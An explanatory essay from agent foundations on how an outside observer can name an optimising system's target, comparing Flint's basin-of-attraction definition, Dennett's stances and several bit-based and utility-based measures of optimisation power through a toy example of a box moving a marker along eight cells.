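# Identifying what an optimising system is aiming at, and relative to whom

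## The problem of naming a system's target from outside

In agent foundations, a field that tries to define agents mathematically, optimisation means any process that steers the world into a small part of what could have happened, and that small part is the target. A thermostat steers a room into a narrow band of temperatures, and a chess player steers a game towards positions in which the opposing king has no escape. The subject also has a history in the philosophy of mind, where Daniel Dennett argued from 1971 onwards about when it makes sense to credit a thing with beliefs and desires. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a reference page from a group that works on agent foundations, reports general agreement that the concept is central but no agreement on exactly what it is, "either formally or intuitively".

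A thrown stone, a thermostat and a chess player all bring something to an end state. The stone comes to rest on the ground, the room settles near twenty degrees, and the game ends in checkmate if the player is good. The same physics governs all three. Yet almost everyone would mention the wish to win when describing the chess player, hardly anyone would say the stone was aiming at the spot where it landed, and the thermostat falls somewhere in between.

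*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) takes a similar trio from Dennett, a stone, a thermostat and a game player, and compares a mechanical description of each with one that cites a goal. Saying that a stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain its parabolic path. Explaining the path requires Newton's laws, which make the goal unnecessary. For the thermostat, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". The game player is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program. This network plays at a high level even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" takes nine words.

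Anyone who wants to name a system's target from outside therefore faces three questions. The first is how to describe a target, for example as a region of possible states or as the top of a ranking. The second is whether the person modelling the system fixes that description, or the system itself does through its beliefs and aims. The third is how an observer can find the target when most systems, unlike a thermostat with a marked dial, don't display it.

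### A box and eight cells

Suppose a box moves a marker along a row of eight cells, numbered 1 to 8 from left to right. At each clock tick, the box moves the marker one cell left or right, or leaves it where it is. The marker starts at cell 2, moves through 3, 4 and 5 to cell 6, and stays there. An observer has watched all this but cannot open the box. Is the box aiming for cell 6?

The *modeller* is the outside observer who describes the system and attributes a target to it. The modeller first chooses a *state space*, the set of all configurations the system could be in under the chosen description. For the box, that might be the eight positions of the marker. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states the system passes through, here 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6. An *outcome* is whatever the modeller counts as the result, here the marker coming to rest at cell 6. Orseau and colleagues use "trajectory"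 a little differently, to mean the step-by-step record of a system's inputs and outputs. For the box, this record might list each position of the marker and the shift that followed.

A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from worse to better without specifying how much better. For example, ranking the cells by closeness to cell 6 puts 6 first, then 5 and 7 tied, then 4 and 8 tied, then 3, 2 and 1 in that order. *Order-theoretic optimization* gives two properties that make a ranking an ordering: any two different items can be compared, and if a ranks below b and b below c, then a ranks below c. The same page rightly urges caution about the word "preference", because a modeller can rank positions for a marble in a groove even though the marble has no preferences.

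A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, so it can rank gambles as well as outcomes. An ordering that puts cell 6 above cell 5 and cell 5 above cell 1 does not determine whether cell 5 for certain is better than a coin toss between cells 6 and 1. If cells 6, 5 and 1 have utilities 10, 9 and 0, the certain option is better, because it has utility 9 and the toss has an average utility of 5. If cell 5 has utility 2 instead, the toss is better, though the ranking of the cells is the same. Orseau and colleagues use a utility function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the whole history so far at every step, so it can reward the route as well as the end.

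A *policy* is the rule, possibly a random one, for how a system's actions depend on what it observes. Formally, it gives a probability for each possible action, given everything the system has observed and done so far. One policy for the box would be to shift the marker right whenever it is left of cell 6, shift it left whenever it is right of cell 6, and otherwise leave it. Another would be to shift it right four times and then stop. Starting from cell 2, both policies produce the run the observer saw.

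To say how remarkable an outcome is, the modeller needs to compare it with a *baseline*, the probability distribution over outcomes that the modeller expects if no optimisation is going on. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) describes such a default as what one believes will happen either if the agent does not act or if it takes some default action. A modeller who knows nothing else about the box might give each cell a probability of 1/8. If the table visibly slopes to the right, the baseline should shift probability towards cell 8.

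A *bit* is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Picking out one cell among eight equally likely ones takes three bits, because halving eight three times leaves one. An event of probability p carries −log₂ p bits. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses bits to measure how improbable it would be to do at least as well without optimisation.

The *description length* of a thing is the length in bits of its shortest description in some fixed language. A million digits that repeat 01 have a short description, since a short program can print them, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. When the language is a universal programming language, one that can express any computation, description length is called Kolmogorov complexity. Orseau and colleagues use description length to judge how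 plausible a description is before seeing any evidence. In one version of their scheme, a mechanical description of length ℓ gets the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a description ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight.

### The physical and the intentional stance

The stone, the thermostat and the chess player differ in which way of predicting them is most useful. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) sets out the options using a chess-playing computer. Someone taking the *physical stance* predicts what an object will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. They could in principle predict the computer's move by tracing the energy through the whole machine, though Dennett thought this pointless. The physical stance is useful when things go wrong, because no other stance can predict a breakdown. Someone taking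 the *design stance* ignores what the object is made of and assumes it will work as its designers intended, which is how nearly everyone predicts when an alarm clock will ring.

To take the *intentional stance* is to treat the machine as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes how this works. One decides to treat the object as rational, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. This doesn't require looking inside the object. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, people can predict that it will go towards the cheese without having studied mice. A person can also change stance towards a chess computer, adopting the intentional stance to play against it, the design stance to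 redesign it and the physical stance to repair it.

Orseau and colleagues leave out the design stance and contrast only the physical and intentional stances. For them, the choice between the two depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently the observer can apply each kind of explanation. In 1971 Dennett held that something is an intentional system only relative to how an observer tries to predict it. In 1981 he instead emphasised that, although anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, whether it would succeed is a perfectly objective fact.

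### What would justify "the box wants cell 6"

One run from cell 2 to cell 6 is weak evidence of what the box is aiming at. The row may dip at cell 6, so that a loose marker would settle there whatever the box did. The box may contain clockwork that shifts the marker four times and then runs down. It may move the marker at random and have happened to stop at cell 6. Or it may contain a sensor that reads the marker's position and a motor that corrects it. "It wants cell 6" sounds natural for the sensor and odd for the clockwork, but all four explanations fit the same run.

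As *Defining optimization* points out, one could also say of any trajectory that the system was optimising for its exact outcome. If the marker had stopped at cell 3, the observer could have said with equal confidence that the box wanted cell 3. Yudkowsky raises the same difficulty by asking how anyone knows, when thirty coin tosses give some random-looking string, that no mind wanted precisely that string. Dennett uses the lectern in his lecture room, which one can describe as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. The lectern does stay there, but everyone already knew it would, and Dennett had chosen its beliefs and desires to fit, so the description doesn't help the audience predict anything they couldn't predict before.

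A justification would have to cover runs that the observer has not yet seen, such as where the marker goes from cell 8, or what happens if somebody pushes it back to cell 4 halfway through. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, includes such cases in the definition of an optimising system, which tends towards a small set of configurations from a wide range of starting points and despite disturbances. Many things that end up somewhere do not behave like this. If someone moves one billiard ball a few inches while the balls are still bouncing around the table, the balls will probably come to rest in quite different places, and a satellite given a small push has no tendency to return to its old orbit.

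The observer reads the number 6 off the row, but nothing inside the box need correspond to it. If the box is moving the marker towards a lamp that hangs over that cell, "cell 6" is the right name for the target only until somebody moves the lamp. Or the mechanism may not register the boundaries between cells 5, 6, 7 and 8 at all. An observer who divides the row into a left half and a right half sees the marker end in one of two places instead of one of eight, and under an even baseline the same event carries one bit instead of three. Measuring with a finer ruler might reveal something that the cells hide, for instance that the marker always rests two millimetres to the left of the cell's centre. Whoever painted the numbers on the row decided how people would talk about it, but it is much less clear whether that person also decided what the box is aiming at.

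### Design purpose, represented goal and actual tendency

People who ask what a system is "for" or "after" may mean any of three things. The *design purpose* of a system is what somebody built it to do, or what a selection process favoured it for doing. A *represented goal* is a criterion that the system stores and compares its options against. The *actual tendency* is the outcome the system steers towards, regardless of what anyone intended or what it stores.

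A design purpose does not need a designer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* cites biologists' claims that eagles' wings are designed for soaring, and that one function of stotting, the high stiff-legged leap of some antelopes, is to signal to predators that the antelope has detected them. Neither claim implies that the animal has a goal in mind. Natural selection can favour a trait for an effect that the animal does not represent.

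Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use a bottle cap to distinguish purpose from goal. A person found the cap's shape by searching through possible tools for one that would keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself does no searching. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimiser" for a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective the system explicitly represents. Whether something is an optimiser in this sense depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. Dovetail uses "optimizing system" more broadly, for any system whose trajectory climbs a given ranking of states. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl would qualify if the ranking favours lower positions.

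Hubinger and colleagues use the term "behavioral objective" for what a system appears, from its behaviour, to be optimising. More precisely, it is the function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer a reward or utility function from observed behaviour, given assumptions about how the system chooses what to do. Arguably even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, but it may be a useless one that assigns 1 to whatever the cap does and 0 to anything else.

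Human beings show how much purpose and goal can differ. To a first approximation, evolution selected them for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on copies of their genes, directly or through relatives. But people mostly do not care how common their gene variants are in the population, and some decide not to have children in order to pursue other things they care about. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they do not expect it to hold up under intense scrutiny.

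The box's design purpose, represented goal and actual tendency can all differ at once. Suppose an engineer built it to deliver the marker to cell 8, but because of a programming error it checks the marker's position against the number 7 in its memory. The sensor also reads one cell too high, so the motor stops when the marker is really at 6, whichever side it came from. The design purpose is then cell 8, the represented goal is cell 7 and the actual tendency is towards cell 6. The engineer's drawings would show the 8, and somebody who opened the box and understood its memory would find the 7, but the outside observer has only seen the marker stop once, at 6.

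## The target as a region reached from many starting points

If the observer could place the marker on each cell in turn and let the box run, they could quickly rule out some of the rival explanations. A box with a working sensor and motor would bring the marker to cell 6 from anywhere on the row. Clockwork that shifts the marker four cells to the right would take it from cell 1 to cell 5, and from cell 3 to cell 7. Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* depends on this difference, since it requires a system to tend towards a target set from a larger set of starting states, despite disturbances.

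### Flint's definition, clause by clause

The target set may have a single member, as when the marker always comes to rest on cell 6, or a vast number. If it has many, a disturbance can change which one the system reaches. For example, a push may send a marble in a valley with several hollows into a different hollow. Flint counts this as the same target set because the marble still ends up in a hollow.

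The larger set of starting states is the *basin of attraction*, and the target set has to be small compared with it. Without this condition, anything that stays as it is would count as an optimising system. A rock on a beach remains a rock because chemical bonds hold it together, but it starts and ends in the same set of states, so its target set is no smaller than its basin. Flint excludes a cap that keeps water in a bottle for the same reason.

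The tendency must also survive perturbations, meaning changes made to the system while it is running. One reviewer of Flint's essay calls this clause redundant, which is nearly right, because a push that leaves the system inside the basin only moves it to another starting point from which it reaches the target. But the clause does rule out sets of starting points that meet the size condition and are so thin that a tiny push moves the system out of them. For example, suppose a ridge dips to a pass between two peaks. A marble placed exactly on the crest between the peaks rolls down along it and, with some friction, stops at the pass. Every point on that crest leads to the pass, and the crest is far larger than the pass, but the slightest sideways nudge sends the marble into one of the valleys.

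Flint calls a system's capacity to withstand disturbance its *robustness*. He measures it by how many dimensions the system can be disturbed along, and how far, before it stops heading for the target. A self-driving car can recover from being moved to a different part of the road, but not from a change to the memory that holds its program. Every basin has an edge, and Flint says a system "dies" when it crosses that edge.

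### Whole systems and attractors

Flint models the thing that optimises and the thing being optimised, such as a builder and a house, as one system, although people usually describe them separately. He imagines a sealed chamber that holds a building crew, their food and beds, a power source, materials and a blueprint. Left alone, the contents of the chamber tend towards an arrangement that includes a house. If someone removes a few walls at night, the crew puts them back the next day. The state space covers every arrangement of everything in the chamber, including the crew, so an accident that kills the builders perturbs the system just as a fire in the timber does.

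A modeller who looks only at the thing being optimised leaves out whatever makes it change, which is one reason to model the whole system. For a computer that minimises a function, Flint insists that the state space be the computer's physical states rather than the numbers the function accepts, because numbers don't change by themselves. He also wants to avoid the difficulties that Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski describe in their work on embedded agency, which concerns agents made of the same stuff as the world they act on. Theories that place the agent outside its environment struggle, for example, to explain how it could reason about changing itself. The reviewer doubts that Flint's definition helps much here, arguing that the hard part of the problem is learning. The reviewer says an agent can steer a whole class of possible worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in, and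 that the definition doesn't capture this.

Some systems divide fairly cleanly into an engine and an object, and Flint calls the degree of this separation *duality*. A robot that carries a vase is highly dualistic. It may well keep working if people move the vase or rearrange the room, but many small changes to the robot itself will stop it.

The ideas of basin and target come from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of states that change over time according to a rule, and Flint acknowledges how close his account is to it. His target configuration set is an *attractor* in that theory. *When is a basin of attraction like an octopus?* (Santa Fe Institute, 2021) defines the basin as the set of all starting points that arrive at the same final state. For example, a swinging pendulum comes to rest at its lowest point wherever it starts. An attractor with one member is a fixed point. A *limit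 cycle* is a loop of states that the system settles into and repeats. The pendulum in a wound clock does this, and returns to its usual width of swing after a nudge. Flint's example of a limit cycle is a satellite in orbit, but that must be a slip, since a pushed satellite does not return to its old orbit.

### The square root, the ball and the tree

Flint's short program estimates the square root of two by minimising (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2. It uses *gradient descent*, which means repeatedly stepping downhill. The program starts with an estimate of 1. At each step it computes the slope of the function at the current estimate, 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of that slope from the estimate. At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. The steps get smaller as the slope flattens, and close to the root each one removes about 1.6 per cent of the remaining error.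 The program stops when the slope is within a hundred-millionth of zero.

Suppose somebody pauses the program and overwrites the estimate with 3. The slope there is 84, so the next step lowers the estimate to 2.916, and later steps keep lowering it until it settles at the square root of two again. Most programs don't recover like this. Flint notes that overwriting a variable that a web server is using to answer a request would probably crash the server or produce a wrong answer.

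Strictly, the state space here is every physical state of the computer, though only the estimate matters for the example. The target set contains the states in which the estimate is as close to the square root of two as the machine can get. The basin is smaller than Flint takes it to be, since he includes every number that the computer can store as the estimate. From −1 the program settles on minus the square root of two, which minimises the function equally well. From 0 it stops at once, because the slope is already zero. From 100 the slope is almost four million, which makes the next estimate about −3,899, and the estimates then swing further and further from zero until the computer cannot store them. With this step size, any estimate between 0.1 and 15 does lead to the positive root. The target is still tiny compared with the basin, so the example stands, but finding the basin's boundary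 takes some calculation even for a program of a few lines.

For a ball in a valley, the state space is the ball's possible positions and velocities. The basin is every position in the valley, and the target set is the bottom, or the bottoms if there are several. If someone shoves the ball back uphill, it will still come to rest at the bottom, but it won't if they cut it into a cube. The ball and valley together meet the definition, even though no part of the valley represents a goal. A loose marker on a row that dips at cell 6 would also meet it.

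Flint accepts this consequence and adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The basin and the target set stay the same. If somebody puts a barrier across the slope, a clever enough robot will lift the ball over it, so the combined system is more robust and counts as optimising more strongly. Flint sees a continuous range between the ball alone and the ball with the robot. The robot also adds new weaknesses. Changing one bit of its memory might disable it or make it carry the ball to the top, while hardly any microscopic change will stop the ball alone from rolling downhill.

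The tree is the most elaborate of the three examples. Flint takes a sealed cube of space, 100 metres on each side, with soil at the bottom, air above and a single tree. The state space is every arrangement of the atoms in the cube. Nearly all of these arrangements contain only a thin haze of gas, and an astronomically small fraction include a living tree. The basin is every arrangement with a viable tree, even one that is still a seed in the ground. The target set is every arrangement in which the tree has grown as large as its biology and surroundings allow. This set is huge because branches can fork in countless ways, but it is tiny compared with the state space. Cutting off a branch changes which arrangement in the target set the tree reaches. Flint adds that the tree would sprout a new trunk if the old one were cut through at its base, which is true of many broadleaved trees but few conifers.

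Nothing in the cube acts on the tree as the robot acts on the ball. Natural selection explains how such trees came to exist, but it does not drive this one upwards. The tree's DNA is a better candidate for that role, since small changes to it can disable the tree. But every cell has its own copy, so damage to a few copies makes little difference. DNA also does nothing without the rest of the cell and the water and energy that the whole tree collects. Flint concludes that a tree does not divide into an engine and an object of optimisation. He thinks that asking which part of a system does the optimising may, in general, be like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

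### Goals that do not fit a set

The phrase "evolve towards" could mean arriving at the target or getting closer to it. If it means arriving, a crew that has built four-fifths of a house when the power runs out has not optimised. If it means getting closer, the modeller needs a way to tell which of two states is closer, and Flint supplies none. Physical resemblance to a finished house won't work, because digging a trench for the foundations makes the site look less like one. The modeller would have to rank states by how far the work has progressed, but could then just require the system to move up that ranking despite perturbations, and the target set would be unnecessary. Flint could avoid this problem by reading "tendency" as a high probability of eventually reaching the target from any state in the basin. His three examples would all satisfy this reading, although partial progress, such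 as four-fifths of a house, would still not count.

Other goals have no final state. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible will try to go faster at any speed, so no set of speeds is the target. Flint meets this problem in his own example of a person working to make money. He takes the target set to be the states in which the person has a high bank balance, and notes that there is no upper bound, so there is a continuous gradient instead of a fixed point. Setting a threshold at a million pounds would not help, because the person may go on working just as hard after crossing it, and a description that only separates states above the threshold from those below would count that further work as no progress.

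Goals of keeping things as they are cause the opposite problem. A thermostat avoids it because it brings the room back to twenty degrees after someone opens a window, so its basin is larger than its target. But imagine a machine whose only goal is to keep chess pieces in a certain position for as long as possible, and which does nothing once a piece has moved. It might work hard to keep cats and children away. Yet it can preserve the position only from states in which the pieces are already in that position, so its basin and target coincide, as they do for the rock. The modeller could fix this by describing more of the room. The basin would then include states in which a cat is approaching the board, and the target would be the states in which the position holds and no cat is near. This makes the basin larger than the target, but the target now depends on where cats are, while the machine's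 goal was only about the pieces.

A solver that works in one go presents a different difficulty. A program can find the minimum of x² − 6x + 10 by differentiating it to get 2x − 6, setting that to zero and returning x = 3. It never holds a running estimate that moves towards 3 or that somebody could overwrite. Most people would still call this optimisation, and the mathematical statement of an optimisation problem doesn't mention time.

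One defence of the definition treats the memory cell for the answer as the state, but this lets in practically any deterministic program with an output. The cell might hold any number before the run and holds 3 afterwards, so the basin is every number and the target is 3. A program that merely prints 3 meets the same condition. To exclude such programs, the state space can include the function as well as the answer, and the program can run repeatedly. The target set is then every correct pairing of a function with its minimum. If someone swaps in a new function, the solver produces a new correct pairing and the program that prints 3 usually doesn't. A solver that runs in a loop then meets the definition, but one that runs once and halts still does not. Another defence is that seemingly one-shot methods often contain iterative ones, such as the square root calculation in the quadratic formula,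 but the inner loop solves only a subproblem, and its target differs from that of the whole calculation.

It is also unclear what makes a target set "smaller" than its basin. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* gives the example of a square-root routine that starts from any positive number and finishes in a neighbourhood of the answer. There are as many numbers between 1.41 and 1.42, a neighbourhood of the square root of 2, as there are positive numbers, in the sense that the two sets can be paired off with none left over. By that count the target is no smaller than the basin, though the routine has plainly done some optimising.

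Counting states can mislead in finite spaces as well. Suppose the row of cells slopes so steeply that a loose marker has a 90 per cent chance of sliding to cell 8 without help. Cell 8 is only one of eight cells, but finding the marker there is little evidence of optimisation. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* proposes comparing probabilities instead, on the grounds that comparing numbers of states tacitly assumes every state is equally likely. This seems right, but it adds a good deal to the definition, because the modeller now has to supply a baseline as well as a state space. The choice of state space is already a problem, since adding variables that the system always resets to zero inflates the basin.

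### The universe and maximum entropy

According to the second law of thermodynamics, a closed system drifts towards maximum entropy, a state of disorder in which matter and energy are spread about as evenly as possible. It does this from almost any starting point, and disturbances don't stop it for long. Flint nevertheless concludes that the universe is not an optimising system, or at best an extremely weak one, because its target, a uniform gas, is too large. The vast majority of possible configurations of the universe are already at or near maximum entropy, so the target set takes up almost the whole basin, and only the highly unusual configurations with stars and galaxies lie outside it. If the target made up 99.9 per cent of the basin and every state were equally likely, learning that the universe had reached it would provide less than two thousandths of a bit of information.

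A system can reach its target from nearly every starting point without being a strong optimiser, because this is easy when almost any state counts as the target. For the same reason, a hot rock cooling to the temperature of the air or a leaf rotting into soil does not show strong optimisation.

The answer also casts doubt on Flint's own examples. When the ball comes to rest, friction has turned its energy of motion into heat. The atoms of the ball and the ground can share that heat in vastly more ways than they could share the energy they had while the ball was high on the slope, so the ball and the ground have moved into a larger set of states, counted atom by atom. The same is true of a mushroom that grows from spores in a sealed box of soil. Liouville's theorem, a general result in classical mechanics, says that as an isolated system evolves, a region of its state space may change shape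 but keeps the same volume. A wide basin therefore cannot shrink into a small target if the system is closed and the modeller tracks every atom.

Flint considers a milder version of this worry, that any sealed chamber will eventually run out of power and decay into gas. He doesn't find it serious, since people can describe a thermostat without mentioning the heat death of the universe. He suggests either limiting the definition to a finite time or assuming a power source outside the system. A time limit doesn't get around Liouville's theorem, which holds from the first moment. An outside power source can help if something also carries entropy away, because a system can narrow its own states by a given number of bits if it expels at least that many bits of entropy. Alternatively, the modeller can describe the ball only by its position and velocity, leaving out its atoms. The ball then does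 go from many states to few, and the omitted atoms take up the entropy. Both fixes work, but each gives up part of the complete, closed physical description that Flint wanted.

### From two ranks to many

A set works well for describing a goal that can be completed, such as building a house that matches a blueprint or finding a number whose square is two. The modeller needs a preference ordering to describe a traveller who always wants more speed or a worker who always wants more money. An ordering can also describe any goal that a set can, because a target set is an ordering with two ranks, inside and outside. But orderings bring back the problem that the size condition was meant to solve. A modeller who ranks every state equally can describe the rock on the beach as being in its best possible state, and one who ranks states by entropy can describe every closed system as improving. The modeller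 therefore needs some counterpart to the comparison between target and basin, to tell how much a system has achieved by reaching a highly ranked state.

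## The target as the top of a ranking

Yudkowsky's measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* provides such a comparison. It needs a preference ordering and a baseline. The modeller takes the outcome the system reached, adds up the baseline probabilities of all the outcomes that rank at least as high (including that outcome itself), and converts the total into bits:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome that ranks at least as high as x)

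OP stands for optimisation power, and P is the probability under the baseline. Yudkowsky takes a logarithm because these probabilities are often tiny. For example, getting a play as good as Shakespeare's by randomly rearranging a book's letters would take far more than a trillion tries.

Suppose the baseline gives each of the eight cells a probability of 1/8, and the marker stops at cell 6. If the ranking puts cell 6 alone at the top, the chance of doing as well is 1/8 and the score is 3 bits. If it puts all the even cells at the top, the chance is 1/2 and the score is 1 bit. If higher numbers are better, cells 6, 7 and 8 all count, so the chance is 3/8 and the score is about 1.4 bits. The marker did the same thing each time, and only the ranking changed. Because the ranking is an input to the measure, the modeller cannot use the score to work out which ranking is right. Choosing the ranking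 with the highest score doesn't help either, since a ranking with the marker's final cell alone at the top gets 3 bits whichever cell that is.

The measure correctly gives the rock on the beach a score of zero if every state ranks equally, because every outcome is then at least as good as the one the rock reached, and the probability of such an outcome is 1. With two ranks, a system scores minus the logarithm of the target set's baseline probability if it reaches the set, and zero if it misses. With more ranks, a building crew that loses power four-fifths of the way through can get some credit.

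Yudkowsky also explains how a ranking can be consistent with the second law of thermodynamics. Suppose a switch will either save the world or destroy it, and nobody knows its position. Forcing it into the safe position removes one bit of uncertainty, so at least one bit of entropy has to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. Yudkowsky's ranking depends on the switch and not on the photon, so the world can move up the ranking without its total entropy falling. A modeller can therefore keep every atom in the state space and treat states that differ only in their waste heat as tied. The modeller still has to choose the baseline carefully. In the example of the ball in the valley, nearly all arrangements of the atoms with the same total energy have the ball at the bottom, so a baseline that treated them all as equally likely would give the ball almost no bits for getting there.

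The score depends on the outcome and not on the effort behind it. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that the formula includes the size of the space of possibilities but not the number of attempts a search needs. If the row had eight more cells at its far end, a box that brought the marker to cell 6 would score 4 bits instead of 3 for the same movements. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores far more, though both are equally easy to press. Yudkowsky answered a similar complaint by saying that he was only measuring the size of the target, because a problem that is easy for one mind may be too hard for another. This seems a fair defence of the measure, but it means a high score doesn't show that a system is clever.

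### Gambles

A ranking of the cells could not settle whether getting cell 5 for certain was better than a coin toss between cells 6 and 1. Alex Altair, who defends using orderings to define optimisation, accepts this limit in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. He concludes that utilities belong to the study of agents, which must choose between actions with uncertain results, and that optimisation in general needs only an ordering. Neither gradient descent nor natural selection involves choosing whether to accept a 60 per cent chance of something excellent and a 40 per cent chance of something terrible. Altair works only with deterministic systems, where each starting state has a single trajectory, so he does not need to compare gambles.

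*Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) argues that this restriction excludes too much, since most real environments are random as far as anyone can tell. It also describes a problem in deterministic systems. Suppose higher cells are better, and one box brings the marker to cell 8 for a single tick before letting it slide back to cell 3, while another holds it at cell 6. The first box reaches a higher cell, but the second finishes higher. The modeller can't average over time, because ranks are not quantities, and so has to choose a single rank to compare, such as the highest, the lowest or the median. One reader replied that only the latest state should count, since anything a system values about the past, such as a memory, will still be present in it. That works only if the state includes the system's own memory, so it doesn't help a modeller who ranks only the marker's positions.

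*Towards Measures of Optimisation* extends Yudkowsky's measure to actions by averaging the bits of each action's possible outcomes, but this can give the worse gamble a higher score. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Oldenziel, who wrote that essay, give a counterexample in its sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023). Three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the middle outcome, for an expected utility of 3. Another is a coin toss between the worst and the best, for an expected utility of 2. The middle outcome scores about 0.58 bits, while the toss averages 0 and 1.58 bits to get about 0.79. The toss scores higher because the bits depend only on the baseline and the ranking, so they don't measure how close 3 is to 4.

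Yudkowsky suggests that a modeller who knows the utilities instead rank plans by expected utility and ask how improbable it is that a random plan would do as well. Vanessa Kosoy's measure applies a similar idea to policies. Ranking plans this way avoids the mistake about the toss, because the modeller takes the utilities into account before ranking. But the modeller now needs a baseline over plans, and the score still doesn't reflect how much better one plan is than the next.

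### MacDermott and Oldenziel's repair

MacDermott and Oldenziel wanted the size of utility differences to count. They thought reaching the second-best of three outcomes should be a bigger achievement if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. This is difficult because utilities have no natural zero or unit. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves every choice between gambles the same, so a sensible score should stay the same too.

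Their first idea was to replace the share of baseline probability in Yudkowsky's formula with a share of baseline expected utility. This depends on the choice of zero. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 1 and 2, the best one supplies two-thirds of the total. Add 10 to each and it supplies only 36 per cent. They therefore measured every utility from that of the worst outcome, w:

OP(x) = −log₂ [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)), summed over outcomes y at least as good as x, ÷ the same sum over all outcomes ]

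Suppose each cell's utility is its number. Cell 1 is the worst, so cells 6, 7 and 8 are worth 5, 6 and 7 more than the worst outcome. These sum to 18, out of 28 for the whole row, so stopping at cell 6 scores about 0.64 bits.

MacDermott and Oldenziel abandoned this measure because it depends on the worst outcome even when that outcome cannot happen. Suppose the modeller adds a ninth outcome in which the box explodes, with a utility of −1,000 and a baseline probability of zero. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* claims that such an addition can make the score arbitrarily low, because nearly all the expected utility then comes from avoiding an outcome that could not happen.

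Adding the explosion does change the score, but in the other direction, raising it from 0.64 to 1.41 bits. The cells are now worth between 1,001 and 1,008 more than the worst outcome, and cells 6, 7 and 8 supply 3,021 of the total 8,036. As the explosion gets worse, the differences between cells matter less, so the score approaches the 1.415 bits that the ranking gives by itself. The same happens with other baselines and utilities, because measuring from the worst outcome gives extra weight to the top of the ranking, and this weight shrinks as the worst outcome gets worse. The objection still holds after the correction, because an impossible disaster can remove almost all the influence of the utilities the measure was meant to include.

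The formula also fails in the case that motivated it. With three outcomes, the worst contributes nothing to either sum, so the top two make up the whole total. Reaching the second-best therefore scores zero bits, however close it is to the best.

### Conditions for a better measure

*Optimisation Measures* takes a more systematic approach. It treats the score as a function of the baseline, the distribution of outcomes that the system's action produces, and the utility function. MacDermott and Oldenziel then set out six formal conditions:

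- A small change in any of the three inputs changes the score only slightly (continuity).
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged (invariance under positive scaling).
- Adding the same number to every utility leaves the score unchanged (invariance under translation).
- An action that leaves expected utility at its baseline level scores zero.
- An action with a higher expected utility scores higher (strict monotonicity).
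- A random mixture of two actions scores the average of their scores, weighted by their chances (convex-linearity).

MacDermott and Oldenziel also have an informal seventh condition, that the measure be "interesting and not weird". They want it to be one that might lead to discoveries that are hard to make by thinking about utilities directly, just as Shannon's measure of information led to discoveries that are hard to make by thinking about probabilities directly.

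Their main result is that the first six conditions almost amount to expected utility. Convex-linearity makes the score an average of scores for individual outcomes, and strict monotonicity requires those individual scores to rank gambles exactly as the original utilities do. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern implies that two sets of numbers that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero and unit, so the individual scores are the original utilities on a new scale. The fourth condition sets the zero at the baseline's expected utility. For example, if each cell's utility is its number, an even baseline has an expected utility of 4.5. A box that always reaches cell 6 gains 1.5, and dividing this by the gap of 7 between cells 1 and 8 gives a score of about 0.21.

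That score satisfies the six conditions, but it is only expected utility with a chosen zero and unit. *Optimisation Measures* claims in its introduction that the conditions cannot all hold at once, which is more than the proof shows. The six formal conditions are compatible with each other but conflict with the informal seventh. MacDermott and Oldenziel later concede that a subtler choice of unit might still produce something interesting, though they call their result "moderately strong evidence" against this.

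Yudkowsky's measure satisfies the two invariance conditions and convex-linearity but fails the other three. If cell 6 is best and cell 5 gradually becomes as good, the score for reaching cell 6 stays at 3 bits until the two tie and then drops to 2, so the measure is not continuous. The average score can also be positive when expected utility hasn't changed. If higher cells are better and the marker stops at a random cell, the average is about 1.09 bits. Altair's 2012 proposal, which divides the change in expected utility by the size of its starting value, fails invariance under translation. Raising expected utility from 4.5 to 6 scores a third, but the same change scores about 0.014 after 100 is added to every utility.

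It is not obvious that a measure of optimisation should satisfy all six conditions. One reader pointed out that a person who wants money might earn more from a menial job than from a successful armed robbery, though the robbery is probably harder. Strict monotonicity gives the job the higher score. The reply was that perhaps only useful optimisation deserves credit, which is reasonable but makes the score measure benefit more than difficulty.

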